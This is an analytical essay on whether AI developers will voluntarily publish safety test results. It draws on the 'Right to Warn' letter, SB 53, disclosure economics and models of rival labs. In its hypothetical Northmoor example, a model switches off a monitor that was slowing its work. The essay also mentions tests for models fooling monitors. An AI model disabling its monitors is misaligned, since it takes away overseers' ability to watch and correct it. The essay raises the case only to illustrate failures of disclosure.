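# Whether AI companies will voluntarily disclose their safety measures and risk levels

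## The claim and what there is to disclose

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or escaping the developer's control. Most of what they learn is private at first. A public dispute over whether they will share it voluntarily began on 4 June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of such companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, TIME reported, and six signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

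The signatories' argument about disclosure is short enough to set out as premises:

1. AI companies hold substantial information that outsiders lack, about what their systems can and cannot do, how adequate their protective measures are, and how high the risk of each kind of harm is.
2. They have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and custom-made corporate governance does not remove those incentives.
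3. They have only weak duties to pass some of this information to governments, and no duty to pass any of it to civil society.
4. Hence the conclusion: "We do not think they can all be relied upon to share it voluntarily."

A wish to avoid oversight gives companies a reason to withhold information only if disclosure leads to oversight, a step the argument leaves unstated. Disclosure often does, since a regulator cannot act on a failed safety test it doesn't know about. But disclosure can also benefit a company, for example by earning it customers' trust or a reputation for carefulness, and the signatories do not weigh these benefits against the drawbacks. They make little effort to show that the dangers are real, because the companies had already said so. The notes to *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* quote OpenAI's statement that it would "operate as if these risks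 are existential", along with similar passages from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The words "all" and "relied upon" make the conclusion weaker than it may sound. Because of "all", one unforthcoming company at the frontier is enough to make it true, however open the others are. "Relied upon" concerns what a company would do under pressure, so a good record is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the question. A single honest safety report would refute the claim that AI companies never disclose, but refuting the signatories would require showing that every leading developer will keep sharing what it knows even when doing so hurts the company.

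They asked companies for four commitments rather than for a disclosure law: to drop agreements that bar criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with an employee's vested pay; to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and a qualified independent body; to support open criticism so long as trade secrets stay protected; and not to retaliate against staff who make confidential risk information public after other routes have failed. The information was to come out through employees, many of them under confidentiality agreements.

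The premise about legal duties is the one that has since changed. The signatories said that companies had no duty to inform the public, but at least one jurisdiction now imposes one. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish their safety policies and summaries of their risk assessments, and to report certain serious incidents to the state.

### Kinds of information and their audiences

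"Safety information" covers five things. Capabilities are what a model can do, including things its developer would prefer it couldn't do. Test results are the evidence for those capabilities, and they mean little without details of the test conditions, especially how hard the testers tried to draw the capability out. Safeguards, or protective measures, are what the developer does to prevent harm, such as usage filters, access limits, security against theft and monitoring. A risk level is the developer's judgement, based on all of these, of how likely and how severe a given harm is. Incidents are things that have gone wrong.

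Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, is harder for outsiders to see than anything else on this list because no customer uses the system. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) drew up questions a company could answer about it, such as how long models run without a human steering them (seconds, hours or days), what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if the model can fool its monitors.

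Charnock and colleagues also discuss why a company might hesitate to disclose each kind of information. Figures on how much computing power goes to internal models would show rivals where research is heading, and might push them to speed up. Describing how the company uses those models could give away proprietary workflows. For safeguards, they usefully distinguish methods for shaping a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe without exposing specific weaknesses, from the particular monitors and classifiers that catch violations, where details could help an attacker. A less respectable reason, which applies to nearly every kind of information, is that publishing evidence of weak safeguards would be embarrassing. A company that expects to publish its findings may also look less closely for unfavourable ones.

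The strength of these reasons depends on who receives the information. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, point out that investors, governments, civil society groups and researchers make different decisions and so need different facts; a benchmark score that helps a researcher is unlikely to mean much to a policymaker. Business customers need to know the risks of a system they are about to build on. Rivals can exploit what they learn, but they also face the same attackers. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon says it shares threat patterns with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

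Outside assessors, who test a model or review its developer's claims, can see sensitive material under a confidentiality agreement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that limiting disclosure to a carefully chosen set of recipients, such as a government agency or a certified auditor, may sometimes be appropriate. The public then learns only what the recipient is allowed to repeat. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by someone who had just run a long project to inform the public about loss-of-control risk at AI companies, complains that assessors must justify in advance everything they want to publish. A company can therefore share information with an assessor while withholding it from everyone else, so any answer to whether it discloses must specify to whom.

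### The documents that carry it

Four vehicles do most of the work.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do at each risk level. Typically, the company names a threshold, such as the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and states which safeguards it will apply to a model that reaches it. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, which is a substantial voluntary record but eight fewer than had promised.

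A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. It should let a reader check whether the company did what it promised in its framework.

An incident report describes something that has gone wrong, either to an authority or to the public. Some are voluntary, such as Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models that it had disrupted. According to Allison-Hope and Wallace, that misuse included a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards.

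A confidential report to a government can contain information that a company will not or should not publish. Such reports may be compulsory, like the summaries of internal-use risk that California collects, or voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the US government invites companies to submit unreleased models for assessment up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access, and the order rules out any compulsory licence (Liu, 2026, *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*).

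These forms of disclosure are poorly suited to internal deployment. Companies publish a system card when they release a model, so they may never publish one for a model that they use for months in their own research and never sell. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a separate report, every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first.

### Four ways for disclosure to fail

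People who say that a company "was not transparent" may mean that it said nothing, spoke too late, published the good news and left out the bad, or published something too vague to check. A single hypothetical release can illustrate all four problems.

A company called Northmoor is about to launch a model called Tern, and has run six tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Tern stayed below the company's danger threshold on five and crossed it on the sixth. An outside assessor tried forty times to get past Tern's filters and succeeded nine times. Northmoor's engineers have been using Tern to write training code for four months, and one night Tern switched off a monitor that was slowing its work. Northmoor launches Tern in March and publishes the system card in May.

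The card contains nothing about the internal use or the monitor. This is silence, and no reader would know to ask about them. The two months without a card are delay. Customers built products on Tern before they could read about its risks, and a complete card in May would not have changed that. The card reports the five reassuring biological tests and omits the sixth, which is selective disclosure. Finally, its statement that outside experts examined Tern and that the safeguards "performed well" is too vague to be proved wrong. Nine failures in forty attempts could be good or dreadful, depending on what the assessor was trying to extract, but the card doesn't name the assessor, give the number of failures or describe the attempts.

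Northmoor has not lied. Lying is a separate wrong, and laws against deception apply more easily to false statements than to omissions. Not every gap in a document is a failure, either. If Northmoor had written that it was withholding the details of one biological test because they would help an attacker, readers would at least have known that the test existed and could have asked an assessor to look at it.

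Some of these failures are also easier to detect than others. Readers can identify a late card from its date and vague wording from its text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of twelve companies 25% or less for their commitments to share information with governments and peers, with low scorers using words like "may" and "aim to". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little on their methods. Selective disclosure is harder to detect because a card with five good results looks the same whether the company ran five tests or six, and only someone with inside access, such as an assessor or an employee, can tell the difference. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to present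 their systems favourably. It also raises the concern of "safetywashing", where a company publishes safety information that gives an impression of care without making anything safer. Studies that count published documents will therefore catch missing and late ones far better than slanted ones.

### Whether self-disclosure can stand in for regulation

Supporters of voluntary disclosure can point to how much AI companies published before any law required it. They can also expect more because, as Charnock and colleagues note, a developer may want to look "best in class" once its competitors show responsible practice, and openness earns trust from governments and the public. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports. But they reason partly from the fact that SB 53 already requires companies to publish a framework against which others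 can check later claims, so the point supports a purely voluntary system less than it first seems to.

This case also rests on the weaknesses of law. Legislation can be out of date before it clears committee, as Liu acknowledges, and agencies often lack the technical staff to write good rules. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues for a disclosure law, but warns that testing methods become outdated within months and that rigid standards would do harm. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford defends voluntary practice as a trial run that gives legislators evidence that a rule is workable before they impose it. This argument supports starting with voluntary disclosure but gives little support for relying on it permanently.

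Industry proposals also tend to include some kind of oversight body. Google's proposal, set out in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), is for voluntary audits that an industry-backed organisation would verify under federal oversight. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the largest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (eNCA, 2026). Trade groups have also resisted compulsory disclosure. When SB 53 was before the legislature, the California Assembly recorded opposition from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, while three other business associations opposed it unless amended.

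The opposing view is that companies can abandon voluntary disclosure. Liu observes that no enforceable rule prevents a company from departing from a voluntary scheme, which leaves only reputation and public scrutiny to discourage it. An article in Lawfare describes a collective action problem in which each laboratory gives up a little safety to keep pace with the rest, and none can stop alone without falling behind. California's legislators justified SB 53 with a finding similar in form to the signatories' own claim. They accepted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that "not all developers" were reporting consistently and sufficiently.

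Anthropic (2025) supported this view when it endorsed SB 53, writing that without the bill laboratories could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic has an interest here, since a company that already publishes system cards loses little from a rule that makes its rivals publish them too. Even so, this is a developer's own account of the pressure on developers, and it matches what the signatories had said from the employees' side. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that by December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all asking for strict limits on AI, on the same day.

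Some people who disagree about regulation in general agree about transparency. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signatories, had differed over an earlier, broader California bill. But in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), they jointly proposed that companies tell the public when a model in development reaches a major new capability, publish the goals and principles they train it to follow, publish their arguments that it is safe, and protect whistleblowers. They wrote that governments could require each measure or companies could adopt it voluntarily.

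US federal law has so far left disclosure voluntary. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits. Neither side denies that companies publish a good deal, but they disagree about whether companies will voluntarily disclose a test result that would delay a launch or send a customer to a competitor that has published nothing similar.

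## Economic theory: when firms reveal what they know and when they stay silent

Economists have a reason to expect companies to publish even damaging results when no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in a separate paper that year, considered sellers who know the quality of their products and buyers who do not. In their models, a seller can prove its quality at no cost or stay silent, but it cannot lie. Both concluded that almost every seller will disclose, because each disclosure makes buyers think worse of the sellers who are still silent, a process economists call unraveling.

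Suppose AI developers fall into five equally common levels of safety, from 1 (the least safe) to 5, and each developer knows its own level. If buyers know a developer's level, they pay a price equal to that level. Otherwise, they pay a price equal to the average level of the developers that have stayed silent.

| Levels still silent | What buyers pay a silent developer | Who gains by disclosing |
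|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

At first the level-3 developer is indifferent, since buyers pay it 3 whether or not it discloses. Once levels 4 and 5 have disclosed, it earns less by staying silent. The level-2 developer would have preferred that every developer stay silent, and it discloses only because the one other developer still silent is less safe. The level-1 developer can stay silent, but buyers infer its level because all the others have disclosed.

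Unraveling doesn't depend on firms being honest or public-spirited, and where its conditions hold, a disclosure law would add only the cost of enforcing it. Economists writing on VoxEU, who use restaurant hygiene grades as their example, conclude that under those conditions a government need only stop firms from lying, for instance through certification and truth-in-advertising laws. If AI met the conditions, the signatories of the open letter would have little to fear, because every developer except the worst would share what it knew, and people could identify the worst by its silence.

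Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight conditions and note that a violation of any one of them could stop the process:

- Products differ on a single, well-defined scale of quality.
- Sellers know their own quality completely, and buyers don't know it.
- Disclosure is free.
- Sellers do not act strategically against one another.
- Buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality.
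- Buyers all want the same thing.
- Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.
- Buyers know how quality varies across the market.

All of these assume that the information is verifiable, meaning the seller can hide it but can't fake it. A vague assurance that safeguards "performed well" isn't verifiable.

### Costs, and firms that may have nothing to disclose

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, added a proprietary cost to the theory, which is the loss a firm suffers when rivals learn from what it discloses. If every disclosure in the example costs 1.2, a level-5 developer keeps 3.8 after disclosing and a level-4 developer keeps 2.8. Buyers pay 3 when everyone is silent, so at first only level 5 discloses. The average of the others then falls to 2.5, so level 4 discloses too, and the average falls again to 2. Level 3 would keep only 1.8 by disclosing, so it stays silent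 along with levels 1 and 2.

Whether level 3 developers disclose depends on what buyers expect. If buyers had been more suspicious from the start and paid silent developers only 1.5, those developers would have disclosed too. Developers at levels 1 and 2 stay silent in either case.

This silence may not harm the public. Dranove and Jin cite a 1982 result of Boyan Jovanovic that compulsory disclosure leads to more disclosure than is best for society when cost is the only reason for silence. In the example, a law would make the three silent developers spend 3.6 in total, while buyers would save nothing overall because they already pay the right price on average. But this assumes that learning each developer's level changes only the price. A buyer who would refuse a level-1 system altogether would benefit from disclosure, as would a bystander whom the system might hurt.

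Ronald Dye (1985) dropped a different condition, that every firm knows its own quality. Suppose half of all developers, spread evenly over the five levels, have not run the relevant test. They have nothing to publish and no means of proving that they have nothing. Levels 5, 4 and 3 still disclose. The silent group then consists of the untested half, whose average level is 3, and the tested developers at levels 1 and 2, who each make up a tenth of the market. Buyers pay a silent developer

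(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.57.

The level-2 developer would get only 2 by disclosing, so it stays silent, and the chain of disclosure stops there. Its silence lowers the price that untested developers receive, since buyers who knew they were untested would pay them 3. As testing becomes more common, developers with low levels find it harder to pass as untested. If only one developer in ten were untested, level 2 would disclose and only level 1 would stay silent, receiving a price of about 1.71.

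This second failure fits AI well. If a system card omits a test result, the result may have been bad or the developer may never have run the test. The hypothetical Northmoor could hide its sixth biological test only because readers did not know there were six. Even a diligent developer's model is partly untested, since its testers may not have tried hard enough.

*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) summarises a 2009 model by Henry in which a firm may do more research in private than it would in the open, to offset the suspicion that it is publishing only its best results.

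### Buyers who do not penalise silence

Buyers in the example pay for safety because they bear the risk, but many of the harms that worry the signatories would fall on other people. A software company that rents access to a model loses nothing directly if a stranger uses the same model to make a weapon. If buyers bear none of the harm, they pay the same for every level of safety, and even the safest developer gains nothing by disclosing. If they bear a tenth of it, each extra level adds 0.1 to the price, so a developer could gain at most 0.4, by proving it is level 5 to buyers who had assumed it was level 1. None of the five developers would then disclose if doing so cost 0.5.

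For severe risks, this is probably the most serious failure, because it would remain however well informed or intelligent buyers became. Models that a company uses only internally are the extreme case, since they have no buyers.

Buyers who care about a risk still have to notice a developer's silence and interpret it correctly. Suppose half of them always assume a silent developer is at the average level, 3, and the price settles midway between their valuation and that of the other half, who interpret silence correctly. Developers at levels 1 and 2 then stay silent and receive a price of 2.25. According to *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small fraction of buyers who always buy as if the product were very safe is enough to raise profits on both safer and less safe products and to reduce the incentive to disclose. Experiments can test how charitably people interpret silence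 in practice.

Buyers may also be unaware of a risk until somebody discloses it. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why all cigarette manufacturers, even those with less harmful cigarettes, were reluctant to discuss long-term harm. Disclosure would have made customers think worse of smoking in general, and a safer brand would have taken a larger share of a smaller market. An AI developer with unusually good protection against biological misuse is in a similar position, because it can't advertise that protection without first explaining what the misuse would be.

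### Price competition and products with more than one quality

Even when disclosure is free and buyers are perceptive, competing firms may prefer to keep their customers uninformed. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) models two firms at opposite ends of a street, with customers spread between them. Distance represents any feature on which tastes differ. Each firm has an even chance of selling a high-quality or a low-quality product, and can prove its quality at no cost. Some customers are content with adequate quality, while others always want more.

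When one of two competing firms reveals that its product is high quality, customers may see the two products as closer substitutes and become more willing to switch for a lower price. Both firms then cut prices and earn less. When a firm reveals that its product is low quality, some customers stop buying altogether. With certain mixes of customers, a firm will therefore stay silent whatever its quality. Because this result depends on the mix, it shows only that silence is possible.

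For AI, distance could be the difficulty of switching to another developer's tools. If published tests convinced business customers that two developers' models were about equally safe, fear of the unfamiliar supplier would no longer keep them from switching, and price would matter more.

Hotz and Xiao also tried to explain why industries fight disclosure rules, as American used-car dealers did in 1976 and hospitals did in 2000. If nearly every firm gained by disclosing, few would spend money fighting a rule that required it.

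AI also fails the condition that quality can be ranked on a single scale. A model that can find serious flaws in software is both riskier and more useful than one that can't, so its developer may publicise the danger to sell the ability. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing" (Ding 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). The wish to sell a capability leads to more disclosure of dangerous capabilities than the basic theory would suggest, but it gives developers no reason to disclose weak safeguards, because no customer wants them.

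### Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

A law could force silent firms to disclose what they know, but it might also lead them to investigate less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish every finding.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, work out when this matters. In their model each firm sells a product whose expected harm, h, is unknown even to the firm until it pays for a test. The cost of testing varies from firm to firm. Buyers know how harm is distributed across products, but they can't see a firm's result or whether it has tested. Write π(h) for the firm's profit when buyers believe the harm to be h, and s for the harm that they assume when a firm is silent under a voluntary system. The value of a test to the firm is then

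- with a duty to disclose: E[π(h)] − π(E[h]), the average profit after a test minus the profit of a firm that buyers know to be untested;
- with voluntary disclosure: E[max(π(h), π(s))] − π(s), where the firm publishes good results and hides bad ones.

Polinsky and Shavell prove that testing is always worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure, for two reasons. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that gets bad results can hide them, and a firm that hasn't tested does worse than it would under mandatory disclosure because buyers suspect it of hiding something.

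In the five-level example, with half the market untested and disclosure voluntary, a developer that runs the test can expect (5 + 4 + 3 + 2.57 + 2.57) ÷ 5 ≈ 3.43, and one that doesn't gets 2.57. A developer would therefore pay up to 0.86 for the test. If developers must disclose their results, buyers know that a silent developer is untested and pay it 3. A developer that tests can also expect 3 on average, so the test is worth nothing to it. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a test keeps some value under a duty to disclose, because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price.

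They conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A duty to disclose makes firms reveal the bad news they have, while voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test and so brings out more good news. In their analysis, the only advantage of voluntary disclosure is this extra good news. Some products turn out to be safer than people had feared, so more people buy them. With severe AI risks, outsiders most need the bad news, which firms would keep private even if they tested more.

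In Polinsky and Shavell's model, however, a firm cannot use a bad result to make its product safer, so the model understates the case for voluntary testing. A developer that privately discovers that its filters fail can repair them before launch, which makes the public safer even if the developer never discloses the problem.

Polinsky and Shavell's results still hold if firms are liable only for negligence, because firms then take the required care and never have to pay. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, buyers know they will be compensated and stop caring about the risk, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. But this is true only if the firm can pay, and no AI developer could compensate the victims of a very large catastrophe. Friehe and Schulte, in *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, find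 that a firm may test too little or too much when it isn't fully liable for the harm its product does. Schweizer, in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, identifies a setting in which the incentive to acquire information is too weak even when disclosure is voluntary.

Friehe and Schulte compared compulsory and voluntary disclosure again in a 2026 article on observability, liability and correlation between the risks of different products. Observability matters for AI because a developer can't claim not to know a test's result if outsiders saw it run the test. Polinsky and Shavell left correlation out of their model by assuming that each firm makes a different product. But AI developers build similar systems by similar methods, so one company's alarming result is likely to reduce confidence in the others' models. A developer may also be tempted to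 let a rival pay for a test and then read the result.

One remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a duty to disclose would do no harm if a government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. They point out that American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for anyone heavier. A rule that listed certain AI tests would leave similar gaps, and a developer could still choose how much effort to put into the listed tests. Firms may also neglect whatever nobody measures. Dranove and Jin cite research in which hospital report cards encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, and a theoretical model in which firms invest in the disclosed aspect of quality and cut back on the rest.

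A disclosure duty also has to be enforceable against a firm that pretends not to know. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes find out what a firm knows, since it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath, which a private auditor can't do.

### An AI developer's reasons for and against

A real developer deals with employees, investors, courts and officials as well as buyers, and each of these groups changes at least one of the conditions for unraveling.

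Business customers are the closest match to the sceptical buyers in the theory. A bank that builds a service on a model will suffer if the model leaks data or gives bad advice, so it has good reason to ask for test results and to distrust a supplier that has none. It has much less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen. Customer pressure should therefore produce more disclosure about reliability and security than about catastrophic misuse. The public benefits to the extent that it shares the customers' interests. The pressure weakens when demand exceeds supply. Dranove and Jin note that high-quality sellers already at full capacity gain little from disclosure, and a developer with no spare computing power to sell would be in the same position.

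Recruitment could create some of the pressure to disclose that customers do not. Researchers choosing between employers may care about harm to strangers, and they are well placed to interpret a missing result. If enough of them avoid secretive companies, a developer that stays silent will find it harder to hire, even if the silence concerns risks that its customers ignore. But applicants who care more about pay or computing power will not avoid a company because it is secretive.

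Legal liability can both encourage and discourage disclosure. A developer that has published a risk can later argue in court that it gave warning, and one that hid a known risk may be liable for the concealment. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) models companies that receive private information between mandatory reporting dates, and finds that higher damages can move them from disclosing sparingly to publishing everything they receive. But a published finding that a model is dangerous may help a plaintiff prove that the company knew. Worse findings help plaintiffs more, so this deterrent is strongest for the developers the public most needs to know about.

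Fear of inviting regulation has the same effect. Suppose officials impose a burden worth 1.1 on any developer that admits to level 2 or below. A level-2 developer then keeps 0.9 if it discloses, but even the most suspicious buyers, who assume a silent developer is at level 1, would pay it 1. It therefore stays silent, and unraveling stops before level 2. Officials could restore unraveling by treating unexplained silence as a reason to inspect.

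Avoiding bad press, like avoiding legal exposure and regulation, is a reason for silence that serves only the company. A developer that admits to a failed test gives journalists a story, and it can prevent this by not mentioning the test. Unraveling works only if readers hold that silence against the developer, and few will know that there was anything to report.

Investors have the money and expertise to be suspicious of silence. But they also profit from a launch that a bad result would delay, and they bear little of the harm to outsiders. A developer may even hesitate to tell them about a good result. Dranove and Jin mention a model in which a firm with a high score fears having to disclose again later, when the score may be lower. An AI company that publishes an excellent result for this year's system will have to explain why if it publishes none for the next.

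A company can also disclose in the hope that legislators will copy its reporting format into future rules. The public gains if the format is good. But an industry that sets its own standards may prefer that customers know less. Hotz and Xiao mention an argument that American medical and legal associations sought limits on advertising because less informed clients are less sensitive to price.

Some secrecy protects the public as well as the company, most clearly when the company withholds details that would help an attacker, such as a working method for getting past a model's filters. That risk seldom justifies hiding the fact that the model failed a test, and it can stop being a reason for secrecy, for example once the developer fixes the weakness.

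When some developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, others can still use silence to hide a low level. If half the developers at every level had a sound security reason to publish nothing, buyers would pay a silent developer 2.57, as with the untested developers, and those at levels 1 and 2 would stay silent even without such a reason. An assessor who confirmed that a developer's reason was true would make it somewhat harder for the others to hide.

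The public has some interest in protecting trade secrets, because protection helps developers recover what they spend on research, including safety research. This seems a much better reason to withhold methods than results, since a developer could usually report that a model had crossed a danger threshold without revealing how it built the model. But rivals can learn from results too. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation fell by 17 percent in the affected markets after the US government released millions of previously withheld reports of problems with medical devices, mainly because firms reacted to what they learned about competitors' products.

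In AI, the reaction could be the opposite, because evidence that a competitor's model is dangerous is often evidence that the competitor is ahead. In Ding's theoretical model, even a warning with no technical detail can prompt a rival to speed up, and the most advanced laboratories withhold their findings most often because they have the most to lose from that.

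## Models of competing AI developers

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview prompted Ding to model why a laboratory would publish a warning about a hazard at all. In the model, the warning proves only that the hazard exists, but a rival can infer the laboratory's progress from it because dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects.

### A warning with two audiences

Laboratory A has run a safety evaluation. Only A knows how advanced its research is and whether the evaluation found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If it did, A can warn others or stay silent. After a warning, defenders patch the vulnerable software or tighten filters. A's competitor, Laboratory B, then keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, for example by bringing forward a training run.

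The payoffs, with the values from Ding's numerical example, are:

- By warning, A gets b − k, and loses a further K if B speeds up. Here b is the return to reporting, made up of the benefit to A of a less likely accident plus any outside reward. The cost of reporting, k, covers such things as independent validation and removing details that would help an attacker, and it varies evenly between 0 and 12. K is 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for any other, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose.
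- By speeding up after a warning, B gets v − c − h. The value of catching up, v, is 10 if A is advanced and 0 if it isn't. The ordinary cost of hurrying, c, is 3, and h, also 3, is the added risk to B of hurrying when the hazard is real. B therefore gains 4 if A is advanced and loses 6 otherwise, so it speeds up only if it thinks the chance that A is advanced is at least 60 percent.

Suppose that 70 percent of the laboratories with positive findings are advanced, and that the return to reporting is 4. If B never reacted, every laboratory with a cost below 4 would warn. Seventy percent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, so B would want to react. If B always reacted, advanced laboratories would warn only when their cost was below 1, and the others only when theirs was below 3. Advanced laboratories would then issue only 44 percent of warnings, too few for reacting to be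 worth B's effort.

The equilibrium lies between these extremes. B speeds up after 60.61 percent of warnings, which reduces an advanced laboratory's payoff by 1.82 on average and any other laboratory's by 0.61. As a result, 18.18 percent of advanced laboratories with a positive finding report it, compared with 28.28 percent of the others. A laboratory with a reporting cost of 3 would report the same evidence only if it were less advanced. The model doesn't assume that the most advanced laboratories also find the most serious hazards, but if they do, outsiders lose more than these percentages suggest.

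Competition is only part of the reason laboratories stay silent in this example. With reporting costs of up to 12 and a return of 4, two thirds of laboratories would say nothing even if B never reacted. Rivalry lowers the overall reporting rate from 33 percent to 21 percent. Ding chose these values for illustration, so these percentages mean little. The more robust result is that advanced laboratories report less whenever warnings sometimes provoke a rival and they have more to lose from the rival's reaction.

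### When warnings make an accident less likely

In the same model, voluntary warnings lower the risk of an accident if laboratories get no outside reward for reporting, even though some of those warnings make a rival speed up.

Ding infers this from the laboratory's own choice. A laboratory that warns pays the cost of reporting and may lose business to a faster rival, and its only compensation is a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt it too. If it expected the rival's haste to add more risk than the defenders removed, it would have kept quiet. Formally, a laboratory warns only if

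L(σ − dx) ≥ k + Jx − s,

where L is its loss in an accident, σ is how much the defenders lower the probability of one, d is how much a faster rival raises it, x is the chance that the rival speeds up, J is the purely commercial part of the laboratory's loss from pursuit, and s is the outside reward. When s is zero, the right-hand side is positive for any laboratory with a reporting cost, so σ must be larger than dx. In the example σ is 3 percentage points and d is 4, so warnings reduce risk as long as fewer than three quarters of them provoke the rival.

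A large reward can reverse the result, because a laboratory may then warn even when it expects the warning to increase the risk. When the return to reporting is 4, warnings lower the accident probability by 0.0244 percentage points. If a bigger reward raises the return to 7, every warning provokes the rival, B, and the accident probability rises by 0.0767 percentage points. The reward draws in more advanced laboratories, which gives B more reason to chase. Yet the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories rises only from 60 to 60.87 percent, so a regulator that looked only at the warnings would not notice that they had become harmful. A modest reward of 1.725 works best in the example, lowering the accident probability by 0.0394 percentage points.

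Outside rewards don't have to come from a government. Ding counts publicity and legal protection as rewards for companies that comply with a rule. A developer also gets a reward if it announces a danger partly to advertise the ability behind it, so the reassuring result doesn't automatically apply to its warning.

The result also does not imply that laboratories will warn often. In the example, without an outside reward, the return is only 0.75 and laboratories report about 4 percent of their positive findings. The accident probability starts at 3.6 percent and falls by 0.0202 percentage points. It would fall by 0.6 percentage points if defenders learned of every hazard and the rival never reacted.

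With a return that low, complete silence is also an equilibrium. If B assumed that any warning came from an advanced laboratory, it would speed up whenever it received one, and fear of that would keep everyone quiet. Ding argues that this silence is fragile because less advanced laboratories have more to gain by breaking it, so B should attribute a surprise warning to one of them. This argument depends on B reasoning quite finely about something it has never seen happen.

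### Public and confidential reporting

Ding then lets A report to defenders through a confidential channel that B can't observe. The channel reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the accident probability by 2 points instead of 3, and using it returns 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced laboratory gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially but avoids a possible loss of 3, so it prefers the confidential channel whenever the chance of pursuit is above 0.25 ÷ 3, or 8.33 percent.

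This limits how often B can pursue laboratories that warn publicly. If B did so more often, all the advanced laboratories would report confidentially, only the others would warn publicly, and B would have no reason to pursue them. B therefore pursues after 8.33 percent of public warnings, down from 60.61 percent. Reporting rises to 31.25 percent among advanced laboratories and 32.64 percent among the others. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report use the confidential channel, while the others all report publicly. The accident probability falls by 0.1593 points, compared with 0.0244 before.

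The table compares the arrangements. Its last two rows apply the same values to a perfectly enforced duty to report, assuming that the duty doesn't change which tests laboratories run.

| Arrangement | Positive findings reported | Public warnings that provoke the rival | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, public, no outside reward | 4.0% | 11.4% | −0.0202 |
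| Voluntary, public, return of 4 | 21.2% | 60.6% | −0.0244 |
| Voluntary, public, return of 7 | 38.3% | 100% | +0.0767 |
| Voluntary, public (return of 4) or confidential (3.75) | 31.7% | 8.3% | −0.1593 |
| Compulsory, public | 100% | 100% | +0.2 |
| Compulsory, confidential | 100% | no public warnings | −0.4 |

Compulsory publication does worst here because advanced laboratories can no longer stay silent. They issue 70 percent of the reports, so B reacts every time. Compulsory publication increases risk because a hurrying rival is assumed to add more risk (4 points) than defenders remove (3 points). If defenders removed 5 points, it would make everyone safer.

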